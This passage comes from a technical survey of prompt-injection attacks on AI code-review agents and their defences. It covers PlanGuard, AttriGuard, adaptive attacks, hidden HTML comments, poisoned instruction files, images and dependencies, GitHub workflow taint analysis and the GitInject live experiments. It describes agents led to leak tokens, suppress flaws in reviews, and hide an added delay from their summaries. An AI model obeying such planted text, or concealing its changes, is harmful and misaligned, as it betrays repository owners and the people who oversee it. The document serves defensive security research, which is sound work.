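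The intent verifier makes PlanGuard usable by reducing the share of legitimate actions it wrongly blocks, from 27% to 0.97% in one half of the test set and from 38% to 3.28% in the other. The verifier is also the weaker part of the design, because it reads the proposed call's arguments and the agent's stated reasons for the call, and planted text can influence both. InjecAgent may not have tested the verifier much, because most of its attacks use tools that the user's task doesn't need, and PlanGuard blocks those by name.

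When an agent reviews code, the planner can't know which files the review will need or what the comment should contain, so almost every `read_file` and `post_comment` call would go to the verifier. Whether the agent could open a private configuration file would then depend on a model's judgement. Gong and Deng acknowledge a similar gap when an agent is told to pay the bill in an email, because the planner can foresee a payment but not the right amount or recipient.

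Gong and Deng argue that an attacker who knew about PlanGuard would struggle to get a suitable message into a tool's arguments, but they didn't attempt such an attack. Strict formats for dates or account numbers would leave little room for a message, but a review comment is free text, so that protection wouldn't apply. PlanGuard adds a planning call for each task and a verification call whenever the arguments differ from the plan. Gong and Deng report no figures for the extra time or money.

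### AttriGuard: testing what caused a call

AttriGuard checks each tool call without fixing a plan in advance. When the agent requests a call, AttriGuard runs the same model again on an altered copy of the conversation. The copy keeps the original request and the agent's earlier actions, but a helper model has rewritten the tool results to make them less persuasive. If the agent requests an equivalent call in the second run, the harness executes it. If not, AttriGuard treats the untrusted text as the cause and blocks the call.

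He and colleagues express the idea as a difference between two probabilities. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the agent requests call *c* after reading the original text, and let *p*₀(*c*) be the probability if that text supplied only information and had no power to steer the agent. The control effect of the text is

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*).

A large value means the agent is making the call largely because the text steered it to. Users of commercial models usually can't see these probabilities, and nobody can remove exactly the part of a text that steers the agent. AttriGuard therefore approximates the comparison by checking whether the agent still makes the call after the text is rewritten.

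The rewriting has three levels. At the lowest, the helper model turns structured data, which can look like a tool call, into plain sentences. At the middle level, it also changes direct address into reported speech, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." At the highest, it also weakens claims that one action is necessary for another. In one test with GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time at the lowest level and never at the other two.

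The agent keeps working from the original text. When the researchers gave it only the rewritten text, it completed fewer tasks, because rewriting can lose details that a tool call needs. The comparison also has to tolerate small differences between runs, so AttriGuard compares the tool names first and then the arguments. If only the arguments differ, a model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

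AttriGuard blocked all four fixed attacks on every model tested. With Llama-3.3-70B, the defended agent completed 54.3% of tasks without an attack, compared with 59.8% for the undefended agent, and took about three times as long. Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points in the travel tasks, which could need up to 18 tool calls. Longer tasks give the two runs more chances to differ for reasons unrelated to an attack. A thorough code review can also involve many calls.

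Unlike CaMeL, AttriGuard offers no guarantee, because untrusted text still influences both runs. For this reason, He and colleagues also tested it with an adaptive attack on 61 cases. The attacker knew how the defence worked, was told which calls it had blocked, and could try 200 versions of the planted text per case. The attack succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama. Allowing 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes.

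All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to hint that the site had more information, not command the agent to go there. The hint survived the rewriting because looking up more information is a sensible part of many tasks. A stranger's pull request could exploit the same gap, since opening another file is an ordinary step in a review, and merging a change that has passed review is also ordinary on many projects.

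Code raises a further difficulty, which He and colleagues acknowledge. In ordinary prose, a helper model can often tone down a command and keep the facts. In code and other formal languages, the same structure may both carry the evidence and steer the agent. If the helper turned a diff into neutral English, the second run might lack the detail that led the agent to open a particular file, and AttriGuard could block a legitimate call. There are no published results for AttriGuard or PlanGuard on code review, so their low error rates elsewhere may not carry over.

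### Attacks on the plan itself

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) seems to contradict the argument for planning first. Wang attacked the planning stage of several kinds of agent. The success rate was 50% against ReAct, 64% against Reflexion (an agent that writes a plan, criticises it and revises it), and 65% against an agent that compares several possible plans. It was 74% against a simulated version of AutoGen and 83% against one of LangChain, both popular agent frameworks.

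The attacker in these tests could write directly to the agent's plan. Wang inserted one harmful step before the agent acted, and software put it back each time the agent revised the plan. A stranger who opens a pull request has far less power than that. When Wang put the instructions in tool outputs instead, attacks succeeded in 2 of 110 runs (1.8%), compared with 48.3% for attacks on the plan. The 1.8% comes from four templates and three models, and other researchers have had far more success with planted text, so it shouldn't be treated as typical.

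These results don't contradict the noninterference argument, which applies when the operator's program stays the same and only the untrusted content changes. An attacker who edits the plan changes the program, so a harness that strictly enforced the plan would carry out the attacker's step along with the others. The experiments do show how much the protection depends on keeping the plan trustworthy. A reviewer could lose that protection if, for example, it saved its plan in a file that outsiders can change.

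Wang also found that the model in these agents reviewed its own plan and often flagged the harmful step, but the software only recorded the warning and carried on. When Wang changed the software to stop whenever the model raised a flag, the attack success rate fell from 48.3% to 10.8% in a mixed set of models, and to 2% or less on each of the five closed models in the main test. The change also stopped 4 of 250 harmless runs.

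Wang explains this with the bound

attack success rate ≥ 1 − *p*_d *p*_e,

where *p*_d is the chance that the review detects the harmful step and *p*_e is the chance that the software then stops. The paper estimates *p*_d at 0.71 and treats *p*_e as nearly zero by default. The bound would then put the attack success rate close to 100%, about twice what Wang measured. The agents must often have dropped the harmful step or abandoned the task for other reasons, which the bound doesn't allow for. The practical result doesn't depend on the formula, since stopping on a flag clearly reduced successful attacks.

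The stop worked only when the software could read the verdict. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, attacks on Grok-4 still succeeded 47.3% of the time with the stop switched on, because the model's reviews often contained no clear flag. An operator can avoid this failure by having the harness refuse any call that the check doesn't clearly approve, though this also blocks more legitimate calls.

### Adaptive attacks on filters and trained models

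Many defences try to recognise planted instructions or make the model ignore them, without restricting its calls. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of these. Some flagged suspicious text, others reworded it or added warnings to the prompt, and one used extra training. The attackers had full access to the model and the defence, and used automated search to tailor the planted text to both.

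The tailored attacks defeated all eight defences, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each. On one agent, extra training had cut the success rate from 56% to 12% before the attackers adapted. On the other, untailored attacks worked only 9% of the time with no defence, much less often than the tailored attacks worked against its defences. Both models were small and are now old, and few attackers would have as much access to a commercial reviewer as these attackers had to the models. *The Attacker Moves Second*, the 2025 study that included a human contest, also found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass defences that had looked effective.

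Later results are better, but not good enough to rely on. He and colleagues tested defences against an adaptive attacker who could observe the system's behaviour but not the model's internals. Adaptive attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injection, in 24.6% of cases, compared with 1.6% for fixed attacks. Against PromptArmor, which asks a model to remove planted instructions, the success rate rose from 0% to 29.5% on Gemini and 41.0% on Llama. Against MELON, a detector, it rose from 0% to 82.0% on Gemini. These rates can't be compared directly with those of Zhan and colleagues because the attacks, models and tasks all differ.

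Newer models are also harder to attack even without added defences, as Kurakin and colleagues found with Gemini 4 Argon. Training and filtering can therefore make attacks considerably harder, but neither has produced a ban that holds against a persistent attacker.

In CaMeL and Baya, the model that chooses the tools never reads the planted text, so better wording can't defeat them in the same way. An attacker would have to use something the design leaves open, such as a free-text argument, a branch in the program or an error message that repeats planted text. The tests of Baya used prepared attack templates and didn't search for such routes. Their 0% result is good evidence that the system followed its design under those attacks, but weaker evidence that its implementation has no mistakes an attacker could find.

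### Where to enforce a ban

The maintainers in the four-tool example could place their ban on merging in any of four places.

| Place | What happens if the model requests a merge | What the ban depends on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness runs the call | The model's obedience |
| List of offered tools | The harness should reject an unknown tool | The harness checking the name, and no other tool being able to merge |
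| Check in the harness | The harness refuses the call | A correct check that actually stops the call |
| Credentials | GitHub rejects the request | The token's permissions, and the agent having no way to use a stronger token |

A model can still write a request for a tool that the harness doesn't offer, so some software has to reject the request. Removing the merge tool from the list therefore relies on that check, even though it looks much firmer than a ban in the prompt.

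Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, found that some coding agents didn't check whether a tool call was allowed before running it. They examined eight widely used agents, whose names they withheld while the makers worked on fixes. Most companies' model interfaces rejected calls to tools that the agent hadn't offered, but Anthropic's passed them on. An agent that relied on the interface to check tool names could therefore run a tool its user had disabled. Another agent used its own format for tool calls and didn't check them against its current settings, so it could write files in a mode meant to be read-only.

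In principle, the harness can easily prevent both failures by comparing every requested tool name with its own current list immediately before running anything. The formal argument assumes this check. Without it, more tool sequences are possible than the operator thinks.

The agents' approval checks also had gaps. One agent let the model decide whether a command needed the user's approval, so any text the model had read could influence that decision. Another agent could edit the file that held its approval settings. Some agents failed to recognise that one approved command could contain another. Seven of ten popular extensions that provided tools for one code editor let an agent use those tools without asking the user.

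The team found 15 security problems. By combining them, they ran commands of their choice on five of the eight agents and took private data from four, all without the user's approval. The findings date from 2025, and the makers may have fixed many of the faults since. Even so, they show that calling a setting "read-only" or "ask first" doesn't prove that the software enforces it.

A correct list can also contain a tool that is too powerful. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, tested six products, including Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot, with several models each. They assumed the victim had connected the agent to an outside tool controlled by the attacker. They used that tool's description and output to make the agent run commands with its built-in shell, which worked at least once with every combination of agent and model they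 tested.

A stranger who can only open a pull request has less power than that attacker, so these results don't give a success rate for code review. They do show the limits of removing one named tool. If the maintainers remove `merge_pull_request` but leave a shell that can use a token with merge permission, the agent can still merge by sending the request directly to GitHub, and a check that looks only for the merge tool's name won't detect it.

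Credentials set a limit outside the harness. If the reviewer's token can't merge, GitHub will refuse a request to merge whether the model disobeyed, the harness failed to check a name or the shell sent it. In Baya, likewise, the process that writes programs has no login details, so it couldn't act on the live site even if someone manipulated it. The maintainers would need to give any job that merges changes a separate token and keep that token off the reviewer's runner.

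However, permissions are too coarse to replace the other checks. A token that lets an agent post comments also lets it leak a private file in a comment, which is the kind of call CaMeL's labels are meant to catch.

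## Where outsiders can plant text in code review

The stranger in the four-tool example put the request to merge in a code comment, but the author of a pull request can write in many other parts of it. People who never opened a pull request can also get text to a reviewer. The text's possible effects depend on the reviewer's tools and credentials, and on any script that uses the reviewer's answer.

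### Entry points

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) sort the places where text can be planted by who writes there and whose agent reads it. Maintainers write a project's README (its introductory page), and visitors' agents read it. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or feature request), submit a pull request or post a comment, and the maintainers' agents read these while holding the project's credentials.

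| Entry point | Who can usually write it | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines and code comments | The pull request's author | In the diff |
| Title and description | The pull request's author | The workflow copies them into the prompt, or the agent fetches them |
| Commit messages, branch names and file names | The pull request's author | With the pull request's details, or in search results |
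| Linked issues and discussion comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | The agent follows a link, or the workflow copies the text |
| Hidden HTML comments | Anyone who can write a description, issue or comment | In the raw text, though GitHub doesn't display them |
| Images | The pull request's author | The agent opens the file with a model that can read images |
| Agent instruction files | The pull request's author, if the harness loads them from the proposed branch | The harness loads them before the review starts |
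| Dependencies (outside packages the project uses) | The package's publisher | Their code runs when the agent installs or builds the project |
| Test logs and error messages | Whoever wrote the code that produces them | As a tool result, or copied into the prompt |
| Connected services | Anyone who can write to that service | As a tool result |

Whether an outsider can use one of these places depends on details of the workflow. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on real GitHub workflows, including one that gave Claude the log of a failed test run and told it to carry out any deployment steps the log mentioned. The attacking pull request added a test whose failure message contained such steps. When the researchers sent it from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they sent it from an outside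 account, the workflow never started, because it looked for pull request details that GitHub leaves out when the change comes from an outsider's copy of the repository. In that workflow, only people who could already push code to the project could attack through the test log.

Attackers can also plant text in error messages, without any such log. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a package that Mozilla's security researchers built to fail on first use. Its error message contained an instruction to run a set-up command, which fetched the attacker's program from outside the repository. The agent treated this as a routine error and ran the command. The demonstration involved setting up an unfamiliar project, but a reviewer that runs tests also has to deal with errors.

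### Text that GitHub doesn't display

Issues, descriptions and discussion comments can contain HTML comments, which stay in the raw text but don't appear on the GitHub page. Most agents receive the raw text, so a maintainer can approve of a harmless-looking bug report without knowing that the agent's copy has an extra paragraph.

Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, dating from August 2025 to September 2026, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, 39 in issues and four in pull requests. Seventeen targeted a project's issue-sorting agent and only two targeted a code reviewer. They searched only for HTML comments and didn't examine diffs, so they would have missed the stranger's comment in the four-tool example. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often people plant text in code.

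Most of the hidden text Nakibly and Babo found was legitimate. Two thirds of the 2,281 findings were projects' messages to their own agents, such as a note one agent leaves to claim a task so that others don't take it. Across ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could type the same note. Nakibly and Babo didn't check whether the software that reads the notes verifies who wrote them, and they saw no attack that copied one.

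A harness can remove HTML comments before the model reads the text. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks offline on five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. With the comments removed, no model carried out any, which was almost guaranteed because every attack was inside a comment. Removal doesn't stop requests in visible text. It also deletes a project's own notes to its agents, but a reviewer that doesn't use those notes loses very little.

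### Instruction files and images

An agent instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, holds guidance from a project's owners, for example how to run the tests, and the harness loads it automatically. In the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues attacked, the runner first downloaded the files of the proposed change. An outsider could therefore add an instruction file to a pull request, and the harness would load it when the agent reviewed that request. Several models followed instructions in these files that they had refused when they appeared in a pull request description.

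Loading the file from the main branch would prevent a new pull request from using this route. Blocking Markdown files is less reliable, because harnesses also load guidance in other formats. Google's Gemini tool accepts custom commands in another type of settings file, and Anthropic's accepts custom tools written as programs. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test either as an attack route.

An instruction file can also direct an agent to text in a less conspicuous place. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports a demonstration by the academic ASSET Research Group. According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, the researchers first tried a pull request that openly asked for a file of secrets, but the AI reviewers Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit flagged it as a serious problem.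 The group then split the attack between an AGENTS.md file, which told coding agents to work out a build setting from an image in the documentation, and the image itself, which contained the real instruction.

When a separate coding agent with permission to edit code later worked on an ordinary task, it opened the image, read the secrets and wrote them into the code in disguised form. The reviewer's part in the attack was to let the two files through, so someone checking only the reviewer's actions would find no forbidden tool call.

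The harness mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet followed the instructions in the image under Cursor and Antigravity but refused under Claude Code, as did every other model the group tried there. Malwarebytes doesn't report the number of runs, so the results show that the attack can work, but not how often.

### Dependencies

NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* (2025) shows that a pull request can make an agent run an attacker's code even if the agent follows no planted instruction. The NVIDIA team first put a harmful command in an issue. A trial version of Anthropic's computer-use agent ran it, but the code editor Cursor recognised the danger and refused. The team then opened a pull request that added its own package to the project's dependencies. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, Cursor installed the package to test the change, and the installation ran the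 team's code.

No filter for suspicious sentences would have caught this, because installing dependencies is a normal part of testing. A reviewer that only reads the diff isn't exposed to it, but one that runs code needs an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it.

A dependency can also write instructions for the agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using a small program that relied on a library written by NVIDIA's team. The user asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library checked for a setting that identifies Codex's environment, found it, and created an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and to leave the delay out of Codex's summary and pull request description. Codex did so, and also added a code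 comment with a request that AI summarisers not mention the delay.

OpenAI replied that this doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. That is mostly right, because a library that can create an instruction file can also edit the program directly, or pause for five minutes whenever the program calls it. But the instruction file makes the delay look like someone else's work. The delay arrives in a pull request that appears to change only a greeting, and it stays in the project after someone removes the library. The planted code comment is also a new entry point, because the next AI reviewer will read it in the diff.

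### What a reviewer may hold

| Power | What planted text could get the agent to do with it |
|---|---|
| Reading files | Open private settings, or credentials stored on the runner |
| Shell | Run commands, including ones that replace a tool the operator removed |
| Commenting | Publish private data or a misleading review |
| Approving | Supply a review that the project requires before a merge |
| Merging | Put the stranger's code into the project |
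| Network access | Send data to an outside server or download a program |
| Tokens | Act on GitHub or another service with the project's permissions |

These powers matter most in combination, as when an agent reads a credential and posts it in a public comment.

The AI companies' sample workflows give their agents very different tools. In the versions that Isbarov and colleagues examined, Anthropic's pull request reviewer could view the change and comment on it. Google's could run five shell commands, mostly for displaying and searching text, and the assistant from Cline, another maker of coding agents, had no limit on its tools. The samples from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cline also left the GitHub token in a settings file inside the downloaded repository. Google's sample prevented this with a one-line setting.

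The event that starts the workflow also affects what an attacker can steal. GitHub withholds a repository's stored secrets from workflows started in the usual way by an outsider's pull request. But automatic AI reviews of outside contributions may need one of those secrets, such as the API key for the model. Maintainers can avoid this restriction by using the `pull_request_target` trigger, which makes the secrets available while the agent reads the outsider's text. Google documents this option for its AI reviewer, along with a security warning.

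### A survey of GitHub workflows

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked in real projects for ways that text planted by outsiders could enter a workflow and affect what it does. They collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories that used a ready-made AI component (an "action", in GitHub's terms).

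Their program uses taint analysis, which marks data from untrusted sources and tracks where it goes. It marks fields such as an issue's title and traces them through the steps of the workflow file. If marked text enters a model's prompt, the program marks the model's output too. It reports a path when marked data reaches either an agent with tools or a script that can change something. It then discards paths blocked by a guard, such as a rule that only people with write access to the repository can start the agent.

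The program found possible paths in 881 workflows and discarded 362 of them because of guards, leaving 519. The researchers read all 519 and judged 496 to be exploitable. These show two patterns:

- In 103 cases, outside text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools. The agent may then misuse a tool, as the four-tool reviewer might. The researchers call this prompt-to-agent.
- In 419 cases, outside text influences a model's output, and a later script acts on that output. They call this prompt-to-script.

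Twenty-six cases show both. One is a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository that labels new issues. It copied each issue into the prompt of an agent with tools, and a script then applied whatever labels the agent returned. The action it used can restrict who starts the agent, but the workflow allowed everyone.

Outsiders could plant text in issue titles or bodies in 86.5% of the exploitable cases, in pull request titles or descriptions in 10.1%, in comments or reviews in 4.8%, and in branch names or commit messages in 3.6%. Some cases had several sources. The most common effect, possible in 78.8% of cases, was a change on GitHub itself, such as a label or comment. Only four cases involved sending data over the network.

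Only 21 of the 1,033 AI actions in the survey had a built-in check on who was starting them. Yet 335 of the 362 blocked paths had one of these checks, while only 56 had a guard that the project's developers had written into the workflow.

| Action | Can the model call tools? | Built-in check on who starts it | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | Yes | 5,212 | 13 (0.2%) |
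| Codex Action | Yes | Yes | 492 | 14 (2.8%) |
| Claude Code Base Action | Yes | No | 227 | 20 (8.8%) |
| Gemini CLI Action | Yes | No | 244 | 31 (12.7%) |
| GitHub's AI Inference | No | No | 795 | 393 (49.4%) |

Projects use these actions for different jobs, so the checks may not explain the whole difference. Checking who starts the agent also doesn't keep out strangers' text. If a maintainer asks the agent to review a stranger's pull request, the maintainer passes the check and the agent reads what the stranger wrote.

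The figure of 496 counts unsafe designs, and nobody attacked those projects to confirm it. Taint analysis can report a path that fails in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs. Marking everything a model returns as tainted also assumes that planted text can control the answer, which depends on the model. The researchers themselves judged which cases were exploitable, although maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the 26 cases they replied to.

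The survey mostly covers issue triage, the sorting and labelling of new reports, and probably understates how exposed code reviewers are. The text sources it considers are those GitHub supplies with an event, so its count can miss a reviewer that fetches the diff itself or whose harness loads an instruction file from the proposed branch.

### When a script trusts the model's answer

The most common action in the survey's exploitable cases gives the model no tools. It sends a prompt and returns text, as in a fixed pipeline. In many of these workflows, planted text can't change which steps run, so the noninterference argument still holds. The harm comes from how the next step uses the model's answer.

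GitHub published a sample workflow with this flaw. It downloaded the repository, asked a model for a one-paragraph summary of a new issue, and posted the summary as a comment. The last step pasted the summary between quotation marks in a shell command. A quotation mark in the summary could close the quoted text early, and the shell would then run the words after it as a command. To exploit this, a stranger only had to write an issue that led the model to produce such a summary. GitHub corrected the sample in February 2026 by having the script handle the summary as data, but 93 of the survey's 519 reports came from projects still using the old version.

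The fixed pipeline in the four-tool example protects the shell only if `post_comment` treats the model's reply as text all the way to GitHub. This doesn't help when a script uses the reply to make a decision, such as which label to apply.

To protect decisions that rely on the model's output, the developer lists the permitted answers, and ordinary code rejects everything else. If a script accepts one label out of five, a stranger who controls the model completely can choose only among those five outcomes. The narrow answer types that Costa and colleagues proposed follow the same principle, but a planning model receives the answer instead of a script.

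The check has to cover every part of the model's answer that the script uses. A sample workflow from Google checked the labels that Gemini returned but not the issue number beside each label, so text planted in one issue could put valid labels on a different issue or pull request. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows based on this sample or close variants, and Google fixed the sample after they reported the flaw. A script that handles one issue at a time can avoid this flaw by taking the issue number from GitHub's event and ignoring any number in the model's answer.

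Every item on the list must also be harmless if a stranger picks it. Nakibly and Babo found a hidden note in an issue on a Microsoft project that told the sorting agent to return the exact values that would let the issue through. Those values were valid answers, so they would have passed a check against a list. A reviewer that merges any change the model classifies as safe has the same problem, because "safe" is on its list and is the answer a stranger needs. A better design lets the model's answer block a change or flag it for a person, but never approve it.

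An attacker can seek an AI reviewer's approval without planting any instruction. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) describes earlier attacks that used persuasive descriptions and code comments to make vulnerable code look acceptable. In the paper's own attack, the attacker revises the code after each round of the reviewer's feedback while keeping it exploitable.

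In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents, one file specifies the agent's task, its trigger, its permissions and the outputs it may produce (*GH-AWTrace*, 2026). In one Microsoft project, such an agent reads reviewers' feedback on merged pull requests and proposes additions to the project's instructions for Copilot, so an outsider's comment could in principle become guidance for a later agent. In August 2026, the repository's settings stopped the agent from opening a pull request, so it saved its proposal in a branch and an issue, and a maintainer revised the changes before merging them.

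### Passing only an issue number

Wang and colleagues also advise developers to give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the title and body with a restricted command, rather than copying them into the prompt. This keeps the text out of the workflow file, where a poorly written script might run part of it as code. The text also arrives as a tool result, which many models are trained to rank below a user's request.

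The agent still reads the stranger's words before it chooses its next tool call. Ye and colleagues' experiments with changed role tags give little reason to expect the new label to help much. Wang and colleagues themselves don't count a warning in the prompt as a guard, because the model reads the warning and the attack together. An agent that fetches the issue ends up in the same situation one step later.

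The advice could make things worse for a model that had no tools, because the model would need one to fetch the issue, and the fixed pipeline would become a loop. Even so, the survey's program would probably stop reporting the workflow, because an issue number isn't one of the text fields it marks.

A code review agent has to read the diff, whether it fetches the diff itself or the workflow pastes it into the prompt. The useful part of the advice is restricting the command the agent can run. If the agent can fetch only the pull request under review and has no other powerful tool, there is little that planted text can make it do in either case.

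## Live experiments on automated code reviewers

An attack on the workflows that Wang and colleagues judged exploitable could succeed or fail depending on how the model responds to the planted text and on what GitHub, the harness and the runner allow. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, an open-source program that tests all of these together by attacking real workflows in temporary repositories.

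### How GitInject runs an attack

For each run, GitInject creates a public repository, adds a workflow and the secrets it needs, and opens a pull request or issue containing the planted text. GitHub starts the workflow as it would for any project, so the agent works on a real runner with a real token. GitInject then checks what changed on GitHub, for example whether a token appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. The researchers owned all the repositories and paid for the models.

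The researchers tested eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacks were meant to steal credentials, list the owner's private repositories, corrupt a review or run up the owner's bill. The researchers took the workflows from published samples and changed only the event that started Google's. They ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times. At least one serious attack succeeded against every agent.

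An attack that corrupts a review succeeds when the review omits a planted flaw, which leaves no record for a program to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore judged whether each review had missed the flaw, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

### The same instruction in two places

The researchers put instructions with the same meaning in the text of a pull request or issue and in an agent instruction file that the attacker added to the proposed branch. The file was named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, depending on the agent.

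| Model | Attacks that worked from pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked from an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
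| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the pull request or issue text, but seven followed the instruction file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack. The table leaves out the attack on the owner's bill, which worked from the pull request text even on Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One of the instruction-file attacks targeted credentials. Google's tool withholds its Gemini API key from the commands that the agent runs, so the agent has to take extra steps to recover the key. The instruction to do this failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it was in the pull request description, but succeeded in all of them when it was in GEMINI.md.

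The other attack targeted the review itself. The pull request added a security check that compared a submitted secret with the correct one, but the time this took could reveal how much of a guess was right, letting an attacker work out the secret piece by piece. An instruction file included a rule for the reviewer to ignore such comparisons, on the grounds that a separate security team handled them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 followed the rule. In a control run without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

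On GitHub, every combination either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. To check whether these results depended on exact wording, the researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each attack and tried each one once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the paraphrases worked in the instruction file and none worked in the pull request description.

Five failures still don't establish that an attack is rare. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper end of the 95% interval that the researchers used is

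*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

For five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack that works in four runs out of ten could still fail five times in a row. Bringing the upper limit below 5% would take 73 straight failures. By the same method, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%. The difference between the two places is therefore well supported, but the zero success rates don't show that pull request text is safe.

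### Why the harness trusts the file

Repository owners use instruction files to tell an agent about their conventions. These files work only if the agent follows them, so Anthropic's action instructs the model to always follow CLAUDE.md, and Google's tool loads GEMINI.md as trusted memory. When the runner has downloaded a stranger's branch, the harness presents the stranger's file as the owners' guidance.

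This differs from role confusion, in which the model misjudges where text came from. Here the harness mislabels the text's source, so even a model that perceived roles perfectly would be misled. In the notation of the noninterference argument, the harness has moved part of the untrusted content *u* into the trusted input *q*. A model could still refuse because the instruction looks suspicious, as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 may have done. But real owners might also ask a reviewer to leave certain checks to another team.

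Newer models weren't reliably resistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the instructions in both files. With only two attacks per model, the researchers couldn't tell whether Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted because of greater ability, different training or a different system prompt.

Anthropic used the remedy of loading trusted files from the main branch to fix a related flaw in its GitHub action. According to OSV's *CVE 2026 47751*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, versions before 1.0.74 read a settings file from the contributor's branch and started any MCP servers it listed. The contributor's code could then run on the runner even if the model followed no hidden instructions. The corrected version restores the settings from the branch that the pull request targets before the agent starts.

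Such a fix has to cover every file that the harness might load. The GitHub user mahangu (2026) pointed out in the proposed correction *fix: restoreConfigFromBase covers nested CLAUDE.md* that the action restored the CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder but not those in subfolders. Isbarov and colleagues warn that the list of trusted files grows as companies add features, so a maintainer who blocks the current file names may miss those added later. They reported their attacks to the companies before publishing, and some of the results may have changed since.

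Anthropic draws the trust boundary differently when a person opens a project in Claude Code. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes Anthropic's reply to a report about settings on a malicious branch. Anthropic considered the behaviour intended, because a user who trusts a folder also trusts the configuration of other branches later opened there. This rule is defensible when the developer knows where a branch came from. But an automatic reviewer opens strangers' branches with nobody present to decide whether to trust them, and an attacker known as hackerbot-claw has already tried to exploit this with an instruction file.

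### Other platforms and simulators

The researchers repeated the two Claude Code attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting site, and on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They wrote the workflows for both sites themselves and ran each combination five times.

| Attack and location | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted review, instruction file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
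| Corrupted review, pull request text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Stolen token, instruction file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Stolen token, pull request text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The instruction file worked on every platform tested, so the weakness isn't specific to GitHub. Hugging Face was the only platform where the pull request text also worked. The researchers suggest that its agent may not separate a contributor's text from the operator's guidance, but they didn't examine the agent closely enough to confirm this. These results come from one agent and don't cover GitLab's own AI reviewer.

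The researchers also tested how well simulators predict live results. They rebuilt a set of code-hosting attacks in three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared 69 combinations of attack, model and task that all three could represent. Fourteen of these combinations succeeded on GitHub, and AgentDojo missed ten of them (71.4%).

Many of the missed attacks depended on details of a real runner, such as a token that an earlier step had left in a file. The simulated shell returned nothing when the agent looked for the token, so the attack failed no matter what the model did. An attack can also succeed in simulation but fail on a live system, because a live sandbox may block a network connection that a simulated tool allows.

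The 71.4% figure rests on only 14 successes, and more than half of the tasks in the full set relied on features that the simulators lacked, so it isn't a general error rate for AgentDojo. The comparison does show why low attack rates in a simulator can't establish that a workflow is safe when it runs with real credentials.

### Countermeasures and their cost

The researchers tested several changes to the workflows against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave each version five ordinary review jobs to see whether the reviewer could still do its work.

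| Change to the workflow | Ordinary reviews completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Keep the GitHub token out of the downloaded repository | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
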